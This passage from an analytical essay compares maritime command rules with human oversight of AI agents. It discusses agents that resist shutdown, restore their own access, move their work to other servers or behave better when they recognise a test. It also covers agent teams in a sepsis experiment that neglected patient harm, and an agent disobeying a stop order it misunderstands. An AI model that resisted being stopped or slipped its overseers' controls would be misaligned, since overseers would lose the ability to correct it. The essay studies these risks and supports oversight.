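Unlike a ship on a collision course, however, most digital work can wait. The telephone company chose to move the records in 90-second batches and could also add a five-minute pause after every tenth batch, so speed is partly its own decision. But companies use agents largely because they are fast, and a company that adds pauses may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. Some work also has to be immediate, such as blocking an intruder who is copying files. The aviation rule on collision warnings is a better model for that work than the master's right to decide, provided the company can define the task as narrowly as that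 rule does.

For everything else, somebody has to decide which actions deserve a human's attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from working out what the human wants. A control centre can check each ship once an hour because a ship's situation changes slowly in open water. Checks at fixed intervals would suit agents poorly, since an agent may do nothing irreversible for seven hours and then delete a database in a second. That is another reason to reserve human approval for steps the company could not undo.

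### A team in which nobody checks the whole

A master commands one ship in one place and can see whether it is heading for the rocks. The supervisor of a team of agents may have no single thing to watch. Each agent can complete its own part properly while the combined result does harm, and some agents may be short-lived copies the supervisor never knew about. The IMO text covers part of this problem with the term "systemic failure", which it defines as an event that results from flaws in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions, and not only from a broken component. But the risk assessment where this term matters covers a ship whose parts its designers have listed.

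*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviour of a team of agents with that of a single agent. The researchers asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They gave the agents 400 patient records to learn from and tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

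The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, and even a perfect program that treated only those 27 would have cost $1,445 per patient.

In the ordinary team, one manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message each other. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, usually running each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two least capable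 models.

They then changed the team in several ways. In one version, the manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote safety requirements for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points.

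| Model | One agent alone | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +79 | +54 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +23 | +16 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | +38 | +7 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +16 | +5 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | −1 | +10 | +11 |

Other arrangements did not reliably close the gap. They included having agents review each other's work, telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The safety lead probably did better because it was responsible for checking the whole program and could also repair it. The manager could read the files but not edit them.

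Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the safety lead's effect, because the researchers assigned the team designs but only observed the behaviours.

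The result doesn't extend to every task. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 to 17 points. A safety lead alone closed little of that gap. The lead and the document together worked better, but diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the difference. In addition, all the models came from one company.

The experiment supports the maritime practice of naming one responsible party, even for a "ship" of nine programs. But the safety lead was an AI agent that worked at the same speed as the others and could read every file. A human supervisor with the same title but no time to test the whole program might achieve no more than the manager did. Neither the AI lead nor a human supervisor could take responsibility for a copy that nobody had told them about.

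### A system that may gain by keeping control

The IMO text defines a failure as an item's loss of the ability to perform its function, and a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause one. These definitions cover a frozen computer or a camera covered in ice, but not a system that works perfectly and uses its abilities to avoid an override. The Manawanui's autopilot held the ship on course towards the reef, but it did nothing to prevent the crew from switching it off. The Code provides for intruders, but not for the ship's own software resisting the ship's master.

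An agent could have a reason to resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish its task once it is off, and this is true of almost any goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite such incentives. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. Some current models sometimes resist being stopped, which even the sceptical philosopher Thorstad (2026) accepts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

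#### When an agent gains by letting itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty can reverse this incentive. The robot in the paper can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Its only goal is to benefit the human, but it isn't sure whether the action will do so.

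Suppose the telephone company's agent has the same goal. It estimates a 60% chance that continuing the move will gain the company 10 units and a 40% chance that it will lose the company 10 units.

- **Carrying on regardless** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Waiting for a supervisor who always decides correctly** is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the move then continues only if it is beneficial.

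The agent gains 4 units by leaving the supervisor able to stop it. If the supervisor stops the move, the agent learns that the move was harmful and has no reason to regret the stop.

The gain shrinks if the supervisor makes mistakes. The table assumes that the supervisor is as likely to stop a good move as to allow a bad one.

| Supervisor's error rate | Average value of waiting | Gain over carrying on |
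|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |

If continuing would gain as much when right as it would lose when wrong, the agent benefits from waiting for its supervisor's decision only if the supervisor is wrong less often than the agent expects its own preferred choice to be. Suppose the gain or loss is 10 units and the agent is 95% sure that continuing is right. Continuing is then worth 9 units, while waiting for a supervisor who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.5. The agent therefore has less reason to accept a stop from a supervisor who can't judge the work.

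Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modeled human error more realistically, with people making mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and found the same conflict. They proved that a robot has no reason to disable its off switch if the human is perfectly rational, and that a robot certain of what the human wants should defer only to a perfectly rational human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

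Making the agent less sure of itself isn't enough to solve the problem. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to wait for the human but becomes too inefficient to be useful. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an uncertain agent might not value learning, or might not be sure it will learn what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may disable the switch, find out for itself and only then decide.

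#### Building in the willingness to stop

The main reply in the corrigibility literature is that an agent's willingness to stop should not depend on its estimate of who is right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent a small set of separate goals. *The Oversight Game* describes their ranking as lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can outweigh a loss on a higher-ranked one. The agent would not give up a higher-ranked goal, such as keeping the off switch working, however much it could gain by finishing the database move. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead changes an ordinary goal so that the agent accepts updates.

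Developers can also reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a serious answer to its argument and concedes that its conjecture holds only where such training fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations. But a supervisor is also most likely to need the stop control in those situations.

Some of these methods reduce performance. Thorstad describes agents trained to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by prolonging their own operation. In a simple coin-collecting game, such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could collect far more coins in the long one. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax". *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that the method also doesn't fully work, because the agent treats a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command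 as if it were certain.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as its best-known arguments suggest. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a stop request is evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. These points weaken the claim that capable agents will generally resist shutdown. But Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether agents would ignore a stop request when the result would be a global catastrophe, a far greater harm than losing customers' addresses. An agent might decide that the addresses matter so little that it can finish the batch before stopping.

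The maritime rule of an independent override remains useful, but an override is independent of an agent only if the agent can't restore its own access, move its work to another server or persuade a colleague to lift the stop. Unlike a frozen computer, a capable agent may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The company should therefore test whether the database rejects the agent's changes after the cut-off, as well as whether the agent obeys when told to stop.

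### No institution behind the supervisor

A master who refuses to sail in fog can point to a treaty, a licence and a flag State, but the telephone company's supervisor has only an employment contract. If a manager orders the supervisor to lift the stop, no comparable authority supports a refusal. No standard examination has tested whether the supervisor is fit for the job, and no register would prevent a careless one from doing the same work at another company. Insurers are still deciding whether to cover the losses.

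These institutions also give courts something to compare a decision with. The arbitrators in the Hill Harmony case could compare the master's route with hundreds of other crossings. A court deciding whether a reasonable supervisor would have stopped the move at 5.35 would have very little established practice to consult.

Shipping's institutions for remote command are also new, and its mandatory code is still years away. Ships had masters long before the 1978 international convention on seafarers' training. On this view, AI agents lack such institutions because there has not been enough time to develop them, not because they differ fundamentally from shipping.

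That is partly right, and this failure may be the easiest of the six to repair, since creating a licence is within a government's power, whereas making software impossible to copy is not. But a remote master who moves from a bridge to a control centre usually brings a certificate and remains under a flag State, and the supervisor of AI agents has neither. A ship may also keep much the same equipment for 25 years, while a company may change its agents' model several times in the period shipping has set aside for gaining experience.

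### The case for letting the agent prevail

All six failures matter less if the human should not have the last word. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal argument for that view. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants and acts on its best estimate.

A robot that learns what the human wants from their orders, and may disobey them, never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided its model of the human is correct. It should always obey only if the human is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the human wants. For example, a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who touches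 the controls by accident.

Aircraft already work partly on this principle. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), an Airbus in normal mode overrides any pilot action that would make the wings stall (lose lift). If a sensor reading is missing, the aircraft switches to a mode without this protection and the pilots take over. The computer therefore overrides the pilot in a task that engineers can define precisely, and only while it has the data it needs.

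Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies on the robot having a correct model of the human. A robot whose model omits something the human cares about obeys less than it should. Suppose the telephone company's agent has learned that the company values speed and complete account numbers, but not that it needs the addresses. The stop order at 5.35 would look like a mistake to the agent, because the move is fast and every account number has arrived. The agent would disobey because it did not understand the reason for the order. Irrelevant extra features in the model make the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, even though blind obedience is not the best policy in the long run.

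An agent has a much better case for declining to do something than for refusing to stop. If a tired supervisor orders it to delete the old database before anyone has checked the new one, refusing delays the work by a few minutes and may save two million records. If it refuses to stop, its mistakes continue and the supervisor can no longer correct them. Stopping can also do harm, but the company can prevent much of this harm by preparing a fallback state. An agent that thinks a stop is wrong should be able to object and ask for a second opinion while it is stopped.

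### The supervisor as a "moral crumple zone"

A critic can agree that humans should command but object that they often have little real control. Elish compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

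One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not display the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled it. Newspapers reported human error and focused less on the instruments, or on the managers who had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe.

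Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the automation had returned control to the pilots, and they raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on other aircraft.

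Elish connects this pattern to aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's alone. She writes that control has spread across the system but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the error, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which they could have done something. Her evidence is a few cases of public blame, mostly in the United States, so it doesn't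 show how often courts blame operators too.

The MASS Code carries the same risk. Under paragraph 8.7.4, crew and operators should have "ample time" and enough information before they take control, but the master remains responsible even if they lack either. A company that assigns 1,000 agents to one supervisor could apply the same rule. It could hold the supervisor responsible for every task and blame them for a decision they had 29 seconds to consider.

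This objection is stronger against command in name only than against human command itself. If nobody commanded the agents, the designers would not automatically take the blame, and customers might find nobody who would. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society. She objects that "human error" usually refers to a system's operator and seldom to its designers. A company that wants a real commander should therefore hold the supervisor responsible only for decisions they had the time, information and working controls to make.

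At 5.35 the telephone company's supervisor could see that addresses were missing and could stop the move, so the supervisor should answer for what they did next. Other addresses were lost earlier, while the same person was watching 39 other agents. For those losses, an investigator should first question the manager who decided that one supervisor was enough.
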